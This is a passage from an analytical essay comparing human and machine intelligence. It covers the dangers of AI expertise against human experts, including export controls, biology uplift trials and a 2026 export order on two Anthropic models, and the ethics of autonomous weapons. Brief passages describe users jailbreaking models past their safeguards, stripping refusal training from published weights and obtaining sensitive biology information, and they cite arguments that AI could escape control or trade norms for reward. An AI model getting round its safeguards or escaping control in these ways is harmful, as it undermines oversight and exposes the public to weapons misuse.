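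In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. The doubt is reasonable if intelligence is the capacity to solve varied and new problems. A surgeon who learned slowly may now handle emergencies that her faster-learning students could not. How much a system can do and how fast it learns are different quantities, so a machine could be ahead of humans on one and behind on the other.

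Chollet, who does not claim to have found an absolute scale, compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so it makes sense to call someone fit, but the fittest athlete could not survive on Venus. Human minds are specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a small number of towns, but when psychologists asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest town next. Chollet concludes that researchers should measure machines on tasks that matter to people, and he admits that the value placed on each task is subjective.

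### LeCun and Hassabis on human generality

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, denied that human intelligence is general. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that brains are "in fact extremely general". LeCun and three co-authors continued the argument the following February in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They hold that people seem general to themselves because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the greatest chess player ever. Carlsen is good at chess for a human, but ordinary computers now play far better, so the paper concludes that humans in general are bad at chess.

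Hassabis argued that the brain is general in Turing's sense because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time or memory, and that they can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. Arithmetic supports the second point. A rule that assigns yes or no to every combination of 100 on–off signals must give about 10³⁰ answers. Most such rules have no pattern that would allow a shorter description than a list of every answer, so no brain could store them.

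No computer could store them either, so LeCun's argument sets a standard that nothing could meet and does not separate people from machines. Hassabis's sense of "general" does not separate them either, because an ordinary computer with enough memory is also general in that sense. Comparing a person with a machine requires a standard between these two, such as success at a particular range of tasks within realistic limits.

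Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling a system general has no definite meaning until someone specifies the tasks, how often each comes up, what counts as success and what resources the system may use. "Human-level" is no clearer, because people vary and there is no agreed list of human tasks. Chen and colleagues partly meet this requirement by defining general intelligence in terms of the cognitive tasks people can do, although others could reasonably choose a different list. Goldfeder and colleagues want developers to aim for systems that can learn to outdo people at anything important, but someone must still decide what is important.

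### Profiles instead of amounts

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the common picture of intelligence as a line running from narrow AI through human intelligence to superintelligence. Someone could weight every type of task and calculate a single intelligence score for a system, but another equally plausible set of weights would give a very different score. They add that people look general only on tasks that suit people, since we cannot sense electric fields in water or dodge a softball while hovering. On their view, a foolish mistake does not by itself show that a machine lacks outstanding intelligence. Nor does a high IQ score show that a machine has broad abilities, because the link between IQ puzzles and other abilities comes from studies of humans.

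In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Tom Griffiths argues that three limits shape human intelligence. People live for a limited time, so they have to learn from little data. They have only one brain, so they have to break problems into parts and choose what to think about. They can't copy what they know directly to one another, so they need language and teaching. Machines face these limits in different forms, because developers can add more text and chips and can copy a model's weights. If Griffiths is right, we should expect machines to have different strengths from people, even when both solve the same problems.

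In *Complementary Intelligence*, Togelius (2026) pictures each type of intelligence as an arrow with both a direction and a length. A program that learned Atari games by trial and error needed the equivalent of 38 days of play for each game, while a person usually needs less than an hour. But a person could never trade shares as fast as a computer. Togelius says of AI surpassing human intelligence that "it did so long time ago, many times, and it never will". He thinks developers should build systems that do what people cannot or do not want to do, instead of systems that imitate people.

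The "never" is misleading. Suppose a person scores 3 for proofs and 5 for spatial reasoning, while a machine scores 12 and 6. Their arrows point in different directions, but the machine is better at both. Different directions guarantee only that the two profiles differ. Togelius also wrote in April 2026 that few if any truly novel insights had come from language models, but the mathematical proofs of that October have made that claim out of date.

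Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the scale for another reason in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that people use tools and absorb other intelligences into their own, so human intelligence has no fixed place on a spectrum. Modern people are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but their knowledge and technology allow them to alter the climate. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we should ask about power, the ability to change one's environment, and that AI is in no useful sense more intelligent than people who use it.

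Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a comparison should state which tools each side may use, but once it does, the two sides can be compared again. We can compare a mathematician who has only paper with a model that has only its weights, or give both a computer. Models also use tools, including search engines and other models. And a person who uses AI does not always add much. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a chess player who works with an engine can hardly do better than accept its moves, so the pair's brilliant play is little evidence of the player's own ability.

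### Tests of the single scale

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, called *g*, to explain this. Researchers measure the strength of such a factor by finding the weighted average of all the test scores that captures the most variation between test-takers. In people, it typically captures 40–60% of that variation.

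Language models show an even stronger pattern. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found a general factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation among 591 models. Krakauer's own analysis used four tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. One factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to specialise in reasoning. Krakauer acknowledges that the fall may be due to chance because the later group is so small.

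These figures justify a rough ranking of models by overall ability, but they do not establish a common scale for models and people. Newer models are usually better at everything because developers have more computing power and better methods, so the scores rise together whether or not one underlying ability explains them. A general factor also describes differences within a group. New cars tend to accelerate, brake and corner better than old ones, and fit horses tend to gallop and jump better than unfit ones. We could calculate a general factor for cars and another for horses, but we could not use either to rank a car against a horse.

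*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the best models have uneven abilities. It contains 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as one that shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to about 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

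Some of that fall is expected, since a solver that is right 97% of the time has only about an 89% chance of getting four unrelated questions all right. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions because models' failures on them were surprising, so the exam doesn't fairly represent everyday tasks. Still, few people who could prove a famous conjecture would have trouble counting mugs, so the results support Chilson and Schwitzgebel. They also show that the weakness is a matter of degree, because even on these questions the best models were nearly always right on the first try.

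An index that combines many tests into one number can hide such unevenness. Two models might tie on an index even though one is much better at picking out the key findings of a research report. The index would still be useful for tracking progress over time, but an employer who relied on it to choose between the two might pick the wrong one for her work.

### One difference in kind or many in degree

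An uneven profile of abilities is many differences in degree by the strict definition, because more or less of the same abilities would remove the difference. A defender of the kind view could argue that a whole profile can differ in kind even if no single ability does, just as a violin does not sound like a trumpet however loudly someone plays it. But much of the difference between their sounds lies in how strong each overtone is, and an electronic keyboard can go a long way from one to the other by adjusting those strengths. Similarly, a model could come closer to the human profile if it got better at seeing, at answering consistently and at learning from few examples.

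Whether people or machines have more intelligence overall currently depends on how much weight each task gets, because the best models are better than almost everyone at proving theorems but worse than most people at some simple visual tasks. A university that wants proofs and a café that wants someone to clear empty mugs could rank the same person and machine in opposite orders, and both could be right. If machines eventually did better at every task that either employer cares about, the weights would no longer affect that comparison.

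If machines could never acquire one of the abilities in a profile, that would be a difference in kind. The best candidate in this debate is the ability to form lasting memories. A language model's weights do not change while people use it, so Togelius compares it to the man in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and has to write notes to himself. He does not think the limitation is permanent, but he expects a system without it to look quite different from today's language models. If he is right, the limitation belongs to one design, and other machines could still learn from each day's work as people do.

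## Whether expertise is more dangerous in a machine than in a person

If a machine's abilities differ from a person's only in amount, the same might be true of its dangers. Opponents of restrictions on AI can build on this thought with a parity argument:

1. Human intelligence designed practically every weapon that exists.
2. States nevertheless do not restrict human intelligence. They punish people who use it to do harm.
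3. Machine intelligence does not differ from human intelligence in any way that matters here.
4. So states should punish harmful uses of machine intelligence and leave the intelligence itself unrestricted.

An opponent of restrictions can defend a model that knows chemistry with the same argument that justifies teaching chemistry to people. Universities train thousands of chemists every year who know enough to poison many people, and hardly any of them do. Society gains far more from chemists than it loses to the occasional poisoner, whom the police can deal with, so nobody proposes closing chemistry departments.

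Human experts have produced nerve gas and hydrogen bombs, though, so a large new supply of equally good expertise could add to the danger even if machines were no worse than people. The claim that states do not restrict human intelligence also needs qualifying.

### How states restrict what people know

Governments restrict particular kinds of expertise before anyone has caused harm, but no government requires a licence for being intelligent.

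Under American export law, an engineer in Ohio who explains a controlled technology to a colleague who is an Iranian citizen on a temporary visa is exporting it to Iran, and their employer may need a licence. Lawyers call this a "deemed export". The rule does not cover published information or ordinary university courses. In 2008 a jury convicted John Reece Roth, a retired professor at the University of Tennessee, under a similar law on military technology. Roth had let a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student work with data from an Air Force drone project. The prosecutors did not have to show that anyone had built a weapon with the data. A judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison.

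American arms rules are stricter about direct help than about public information. A person needs approval before helping foreigners design or make weapons, even if everything she tells them is already public. The rules therefore treat an adviser differently from a library, a difference overlooked when people say, as they often do, that a language model only repeats what is in the library.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments worried that its unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills. The United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia agreed in 1992 to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which gave these scientists grants for civilian research. Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed 602 Russian scientists and reported in 2005 that about a fifth would consider working in Iran, Iraq, North Korea or Syria. Those with Western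 grants were less willing to go. The grants may have made them less willing, but scientists who win Western grants may also have already had less reason to leave.

Israel has used the most extreme method, killing many Iranian nuclear scientists in strikes during a twelve-day war in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* puts the total at almost 20. Joshua Zarka, an Israeli ambassador, defended the killings in terms that fit the parity argument. According to the news agency UNB, he said Israel had targeted the men for their personal part in building a nuclear weapon, not simply for being scientists. But Israel's military called them "knowledge centers", as JNS's *Israeli strikes slay nine senior Iranian nuclear experts* (2025) reports. In the war that began in February 2026, Israel also killed minor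 figures. *Before winding down the war* (Salem and Shalev, 2026) quotes an Israeli security source who said the targets ran "from the knowledge base to the production floor".

People disagree about whether this works. Millennium Post's *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in attack on Iran’s nuclear know-how* reports that David Lammy, then Britain's Foreign Secretary, told Parliament that strikes could not destroy what Iran had learned over decades. An extract from the institute's work in Daily Alert's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the Iran War* (2025) counters that probably only a few people in such a secretive programme knew how all the parts were meant to work together. Both can be right, because Iran can train new physicists but may have lost the details of an unfinished design. In Fox News' *Slain Iranian nuclear scientists raises alarm over uranium, expertise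 reaching black market*, the arms-control expert Kelsey Davenport adds that surviving scientists might sell their expertise, the same fear that led to the Moscow grants.

A defender of the parity argument can accept all this and say that states restrict particular dangerous knowledge but not general ability. Equal treatment would then mean restricting only what a model can do in dangerous areas such as virology. Developers attempt this when they add filters that block answers about biological weapons. But one set of weights holds the model's knowledge of virology, tax law and cooking. If a government doesn't trust the filters and cuts off the whole model, people who use it for tax law or cooking also lose access.

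States also have reason to be more lenient with people than with models, because the law gives people rights that it does not give models. A government could restrict a gifted girl's general intelligence only by keeping her out of school or locking her up, and she has a right not to be treated this way. A model's developers and users do have rights, although Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech under the American constitution. So even if the girl and a model were equally dangerous, a government could have good reason to restrict only the model.

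### Copying weights and teaching people

The case for treating machines more strictly does not require a difference in kind between the two intelligences:

1. The danger of expertise depends on how many people can use it, how fast it spreads and how often its supplier refuses to help, as well as on how good it is.
2. A model can differ from a human expert in all these respects even if its expertise is exactly as good.
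3. So the same expertise can be more dangerous in a machine.

*Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the related argument that whether AI could escape human control depends on whether it can predict and steer the world, not on whether it has every special feature of humans.

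Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has explained why expertise spreads differently in machines than in people. A digital model's weights work the same way on any suitable chip, so developers can run many copies of a model, have each learn from different data, and average the changes to their weights. Every copy then gains what all of them learned. People can't do this, because the strengths of the connections in a person's brain suit only that person's neurons. A surgeon has to pass on her skill by talking, demonstrating and watching her pupils practise.

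Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speakers convey about 39 bits of information a second. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights contains 16 trillion bits. A network connection that carries 10 billion bits a second could copy the model in about 27 minutes, while a person would need roughly 13,000 years to speak that much information.

This exaggerates the difference, because much of what the weights contain is redundant. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated in 2024 that language models can store about two bits of factual knowledge per weight. A trillion weights could then hold two trillion bits, which would still take 1,600 years to say aloud. A speaker also relies on what her listener already knows. When a surgeon tells a nurse "it's her appendix", she conveys very few bits, but the nurse knows what to prepare. Even a very large correction would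 leave a large gap, since a medical degree takes years and copying a model takes minutes.

Averaging works only between copies of the same network, and current models do it only during training. Copying matters more for weaponisation, because anyone who has the weights can make as many equally expert copies as their computers can run.

Human expertise is much harder to move than an AI model's. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan, and his network later sold designs and equipment to Libya. Libya still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its nuclear weapons program in 2003. A copied model might have helped its engineers correct some of their mistakes, but it would not have supplied the special steel or skilled machinists they needed.

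### Ability and motive

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that ability matters most when it reaches people who want to kill. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To cause mass death, someone needs both the ability and the motive.
2. The ability to make a biological weapon has required years of training.
3. People who complete such training tend to be disciplined and have a lot to lose, so they rarely have the motive.
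4. A capable model could guide an untrained person through the work.
5. So more people would have both the ability and the motive.

Amodei acknowledges exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician, sent letter bombs and evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. Bruce Ivins, who worked in American biodefence, seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Amodei thinks such people are rare, and he notes that none of them used a contagious agent.

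A hypothetical example shows which parts of the argument matter most. Suppose a country has 100 million adults, 10,000 of them have the ability, and one adult in 100,000 has the motive. Suppose trained people are also a tenth as likely as others to have the motive.

| | People with the ability | Share with the motive | Expected number with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only trained people have the ability | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
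| A model gives everyone the ability | 100,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |

If trained people were as murderous as everyone else, the first row would rise only to 0.1. Amodei's claim about their character therefore changes the result by a factor of ten, while the spread of ability changes it by a factor of 10,000. Someone who doubts that scientists are unusually peaceful can still accept most of the argument.

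The figure in the second row is too high, because many people with the motive would never act on it. Amodei considers this the best objection to his view. A disturbed man may lack the patience for months of work, or may prefer a weapon that lets him choose his victims and doesn't threaten to infect him. But if only one in a hundred of the 1,000 persevered, ten would remain. Amodei would bet against an attack happening as soon as it becomes widely possible, but he thinks the risk over several years and millions of people is serious.

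Amodei's argument is mainly about individuals and small groups. Governments have never had much trouble finding trained people to make weapons. The Soviet biological programme employed tens of thousands, most of whom presumably had families and stable careers. A state that can already hire virologists gains less from a model than a loner does, although Amodei notes that experts could also use models to do more damage.

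The loner usually has to persuade an expert to help him, and she may refuse or call the police. Rulers similarly face soldiers who refuse orders. Developers train models to refuse too, but users find ways round these safeguards, called "jailbreaks". A jailbreak that works on one copy of a model will probably work on the others, whereas a chemist may see through a lie that fooled a colleague. Defenders can also benefit from having identical copies, because a company that runs the model on its own computers can fix them all at once.

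### Trials of uplift

Trials can measure how far language models give untrained people dangerous abilities. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of beginners doing laboratory work relevant to making viruses. In it, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, were randomly assigned to work with or without language models for eight weeks. Both groups could search the internet, and the only training provided was in safety and in using the models. The developers' filters for dangerous biology were off.

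Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed an effect. The result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or raising it to 2.6 times the rate without them. Pooling the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model users also tended to get further before they failed. But over the eight weeks, they became less convinced that models were helping, while people in the other group became more convinced that models would have helped.

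Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models might double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas. The pooled estimate is consistent with doubling but hardly with tripling, though the two sets of tests may not have measured the same thing.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with models were about four times as accurate as beginners with only the internet (95% range 2.6 to 6.9). Only 47 of the 57 participants were randomly assigned, and the other ten alternated between working with and without models. About 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

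Scores on one test of practical virology show that the beginners did not make full use of the models. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that experts averaged 22%, beginners with models 28%, and the latest models alone 55–61%. Uplift could therefore increase without the models gaining any new knowledge, if users learned when to trust them or let them do more of the work.

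One explanation for the gap between computer and laboratory results is that models cannot convey the tacit knowledge that Denning emphasises. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) gives a second explanation, based on the laboratory trial's transcripts and notebooks. Models often gave wrong advice at a stage that involved no manual work, and many participants followed wrong plans into the laboratory. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial probably understates what current models can do. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against relying on inexperience for security, because it argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. Neither paper measures how much current models would help, which would require a new trial.

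Both experiments compared people who had a model with people who had the internet. To learn whether expertise is more dangerous in a machine than in a person, researchers would also need a group with access to a human expert. A patient virologist who watched a beginner work might well have helped more than any 2025 model. But few would-be murderers know a virologist who would do this, whereas anyone can open an account with an AI company. A model could therefore help each user less than a human expert would and still cause more harm in total.

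### Resilience instead of restriction

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that intelligence forms a single spectrum, but they reach nearly the same conclusion as the parity argument without assuming that human and machine intelligence are alike. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they object that a ban on releasing a model restricts the company that made it rather than the criminals who misuse it, and also denies it to everyone else.

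Their practical objection is that bans on AI will not last. Controls on nuclear weapons work fairly well because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to make and fairly easy to watch. AI has no equivalent, since the main techniques are public and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities scarce, governments would have to license more and more models and perhaps restrict the movement of researchers. A policy that relies on a single barrier also fails all at once if someone finds a cheaper way to train a model.

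Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. Against hackers, this means paying people to report software flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power companies fix theirs. They point out that software testers have long had free tools that find certain flaws far faster than any person can. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders knew their own systems better and ended up with safer software. Against biological attacks, resilience includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would work equally well whether the attacker learned from a model or a professor.

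They also cite past restrictions that now look mistaken. The American government once treated encryption software much like a weapon and investigated a programmer for releasing it. After courts and officials relaxed the rules, encryption became the basis of online banking. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed outlawing bomb-making instructions on the internet. The eventual law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime by giving instructions. Because it depends on what the human teacher knew, it is difficult to apply to a model.

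The case for resilience is stronger for software than for disease. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers overnight, but a contagious disease spreads by itself while governments are still organising tests and vaccines. Amodei relies mainly on prevention in biology for this reason. He also supports compulsory screening of DNA orders, but mentions a study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that good screening would have stopped. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help for a short time. A six-month delay would help a good deal if governments used it for screening, though Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been slow to take such measures.

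Their complaint about who bears the burden also applies to existing controls on people. The engineer in Ohio needs permission to talk to her colleague, although she has done nothing wrong and may never. If that rule is reasonable, then restricting a tool's maker before any harm occurs can be reasonable too.

### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the American government applied a rule of this type to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced models at the time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries might use the models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic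 employees. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a reported jailbreak that let users find flaws in software. The company replied that the flaws it had seen were minor and that other public models could find them too. It argued that nobody could release a new model if the government held every developer to this standard. But it accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process.

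On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the rule on Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his announcement, which includes the term "deemed export." The government had put access to a model in the same legal category as the conversation in Ohio. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Later that month, Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

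Lawyers questioned whether using a model counts as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had long advised companies that using software remotely, without receiving its code, is not an export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the department often sends individual companies private letters about licences but had never sent one this broad. Users of Fable 5 received its answers without its weights, which is more like telephoning an expert than hiring her or copying her notes. However, an expert's answers can also be exports if they reveal controlled technology.

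The models also received less legal protection than the engineer would. She can look up which technologies need a licence because the government publishes its lists. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) contrasts these published limits with the review of advanced models, for which the government has published no criteria. The government had still not released its framework in October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

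| Purpose | Controls on people | Controls on models |
|---|---|---|
| Keep expertise from foreign rivals | Licences to share certain technologies with certain foreigners | A licence for all foreign access to two models in June 2026 |
| Choose who gets it | Security clearances and checks on foreign students | Lists of trusted partners |
| Prevent misuse | Professional ethics and grants for civilian work | Training to refuse, and filters on dangerous answers |
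| Notice misuse | Inspections and informants | Stored conversations, which Anthropic kept for 30 days with Fable 5 |
| Remove the expertise | Prison and, in Iran's case, killing | Switching off the model, if its developer still controls all the weights |

A model that a company runs on its own computers is in some ways easier to control than a person. The company can monitor the model's conversations, which no government could do with every chemist. It can also withdraw the model, whereas nobody can make virologists forget what they know. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours, without physically harming anyone.

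Once a developer publishes the weights, however, the model becomes harder to control than any person. Deleting one copy of the file leaves all the others, whereas killing a scientist may destroy knowledge that only he had. Users can also remove the filters and retrain the model to stop refusing. The National Law Review article puts the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, roughly six to eight months behind the leading American ones in mid-2026. If that gap persists, the government can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by switching off an American model, but not for long.

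### The same request to a chemist and a model

Suppose a man asks a chemist or an AI model how to make an explosive and says he works in mining safety. Either might believe him, and either might give him wrong advice. Banning either from answering would also deny help to a real safety inspector. If the man builds a bomb and kills someone, he is equally guilty whoever advised him, and the police can look for the same purchases. The parity argument is right about these worries, since it makes no difference to them whether the expertise was in a person or a machine.

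Whether the expertise is in a person or a machine affects whom the law can deter. A chemist knows that she could go to prison for knowingly helping a bomber, so she has a reason to ask questions. Nobody can imprison a model, and training it to refuse is the developer's job, so any legal threat has to target the developer. If the developer has published the model's weights, a bomber can remove that training himself and ask his own copy the same question as often as he likes without anyone else knowing.

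## Whether a machine that kills differs from a soldier who kills

When a chemist or a model explains how to make an explosive, someone else still decides whether to use it, whereas an autonomous weapon makes that decision itself. Some people think it is wrong to let a machine make it, even if the machine would choose targets better than a soldier.

Suppose that 1,000 cars a year fail to stop at an army's checkpoints. Ten carry bombs, and the drivers of the other 990 are lost or drunk, have not seen the sign, or have faulty brakes. A soldier at one checkpoint is in the fourteenth hour of his shift, and he lost a friend to a car bomb last week. He has about three seconds to decide whether to fire. Soldiers in his position fire on nine of the ten bombers and on 50 of the innocent cars. A machine that measures each car's speed, weight and heat would also fire on nine of the bombers, but on only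 ten innocent cars, including one carrying a family whose brakes have failed.

### Arkin's case for the machine

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the 2000s that machines could one day break the laws of war less often than soldiers do. A robot does not panic or want revenge, and it can hold its fire when a soldier would shoot to save his own life. Arkin cites a 2006 American military survey of troops in Iraq, in which about a tenth of the soldiers and marines said they had hit civilians or damaged their property unnecessarily. Only 55% of soldiers and 40% of marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent civilian. Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a separate program that would block any planned attack the laws of war did not permit.

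It is unclear whether real machines would do as well as the one in the example. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes a test in which eight American marines tried to reach a robot that its engineers had trained to detect people. Two somersaulted, two moved along giggling under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree, and the robot detected none of them. Bombers would also look for such tricks. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross says that autonomous weapons can be unpredictable, whereas a bullet has a predictable path. Arkin himself has favoured a moratorium on these weapons until they can meet his standard.

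The main philosophical objections would apply even to a machine that spared 40 more innocent cars a year, so an army could not answer them by testing the machine's accuracy, however thoroughly.

### Who answers for the dead

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. His argument runs roughly as follows:

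1. An army may use a weapon only if we can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon kills wrongly, we cannot fairly hold its programmers, its commander or the machine responsible.
3. So an army may not use autonomous weapons.

The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, and they could not predict every choice of a system that learns. The commander sent the weapon out, but the more autonomous it is, the less her orders determine what it attacks. Sparrow thinks nobody can punish the machine, because it cannot suffer. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but are too young to take full responsibility for them.

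The second premise is doubtful when applied to the commander. The colonel who installed the checkpoint machine knew that it would fire on about 1% of innocent cars. Her decision resembles that of a health official who approves a vaccine that will kill one patient in a million. Neither can say in advance who will die, but each can explain why the risk was worth taking, and a court can judge the explanation. If tests had shown an error rate of 20% and the colonel had ignored them, it would be fair to punish her. Sparrow considered the objection that commanders accept such risks with any weapon, and answered that this objection treats the machine as less autonomous than it is. His answer works better for a weapon that roams a battlefield and keeps learning than for one with a fixed task and a known error rate.

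Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, calls the responsibility gap a "mirage". On this view a machine can bear no responsibility, so all of it stays with the people who design, deploy and operate the machine. This identifies who would have to be responsible, but it does not answer Sparrow's worry that it would be unfair to blame those people for an attack they could not foresee.

The first premise may also be too strict, because sometimes nobody can be held responsible when a human soldier kills. In 2005 American troops at a checkpoint near Baghdad airport killed Nicola Calipari, an Italian intelligence officer who was escorting a freed hostage. American investigators recommended no punishment, and an Italian court ruled that it had no jurisdiction over the soldier who had fired. If the tired soldier in the example makes a reasonable mistake, nobody is to blame for that death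 either, yet few people conclude that armies may not use soldiers. Investigators can at least ask him what he saw, though. An army could meet part of this objection to the machine by keeping its records and naming in advance the officer who must answer for it.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser made two objections to autonomous weapons in a 2015 paper, *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. One is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules, so nobody can program it. This resembles Dreyfus's argument about relevance and has the same weakness, since machines can now learn what nobody has written down.

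Their other objection would apply even if a machine always made the correct choice. They imagine a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill members of a certain ethnic group. His country happens to be fighting a just war against them, and he kills only enemy fighters he may lawfully kill. Something still seems wrong with sending him, although he does what a decent soldier would do. Purves and his co-authors think the problem is that he doesn't act for the right reasons. In their view, a machine can't either, because it doesn't act for reasons at all. They conclude that its decisions are morally deficient in at least one respect.

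At the checkpoint, this objection applies to the nine bombers as well as the ten innocent cars. The machine fires on a bomber because certain measurements pass a threshold, and it does not see his death as a reason against firing. Grzankowski and colleagues might reply that a sufficiently sophisticated machine could, in their undemanding sense, have beliefs and desires and so act for reasons. Purves and his co-authors would require more, perhaps including moral experience.

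It also matters whose reasons we should examine. Nobody objects to a sniper's bullet for lacking reasons, because the sniper has them. If the checkpoint machine is like a bullet, the reasons that matter are the colonel's, and they may be excellent. The objection therefore applies only to a machine that makes the decision itself, as a soldier would, but cannot have reasons for it. Such a machine may be possible, but its lack of reasons would be only one deficiency, and the people in the 40 cars it would spare could reasonably think their lives matter more.

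### Being killed by a machine

Christof Heyns, then the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in 2013. He later developed the argument that they violate human dignity, because a machine that selects a woman as a target treats her as a set of data. She cannot appeal to it for mercy, and no human considers whether she in particular should die.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that it makes no difference to a victim's dignity whether a bomb comes from an autonomous weapon or a piloted aircraft. Gunners also fire shells at map coordinates miles away without considering anyone in particular. And a soldier who shouts insults while shooting a prisoner treats her with less respect than a machine does.

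A better version of the argument concerns the army's behaviour rather than the machine's. If a state executed prisoners on the verdict of an accurate machine, many of them would still object that nobody had listened to them. By leaving the decision to a machine, the state would show that it did not think their lives worth anyone's attention. This objection is strong against a planned killing, when officers have days to consider whether a particular man should die, but weaker at the checkpoint, where the soldier has three seconds and sees only headlights. An army that uses a machine there to make the checkpoint safer for the family arguably shows more concern for them than one that insists on a soldier deciding whether to fire.

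### Machines that trade one value for another

Sarma's main argument is that systems built to optimise cannot respond to norms:

1. To respond to norms, a system must treat some acts as forbidden, not just as costly, and must be able to stop when it is about to do one.
2. Training by reward combines everything the system should care about into a single score.
3. A system that maximises a single score will do anything if the gain elsewhere is large enough.
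4. So systems built this way cannot respond to norms.

In Sarma's illustration, if accuracy is worth 100 points, a system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction. Sarma writes mainly about language models, but the argument covers any system that only maximises a score. Applied to the checkpoint, it implies that the machine has no rule against killing families and will kill one if the points gained exceed the points lost.

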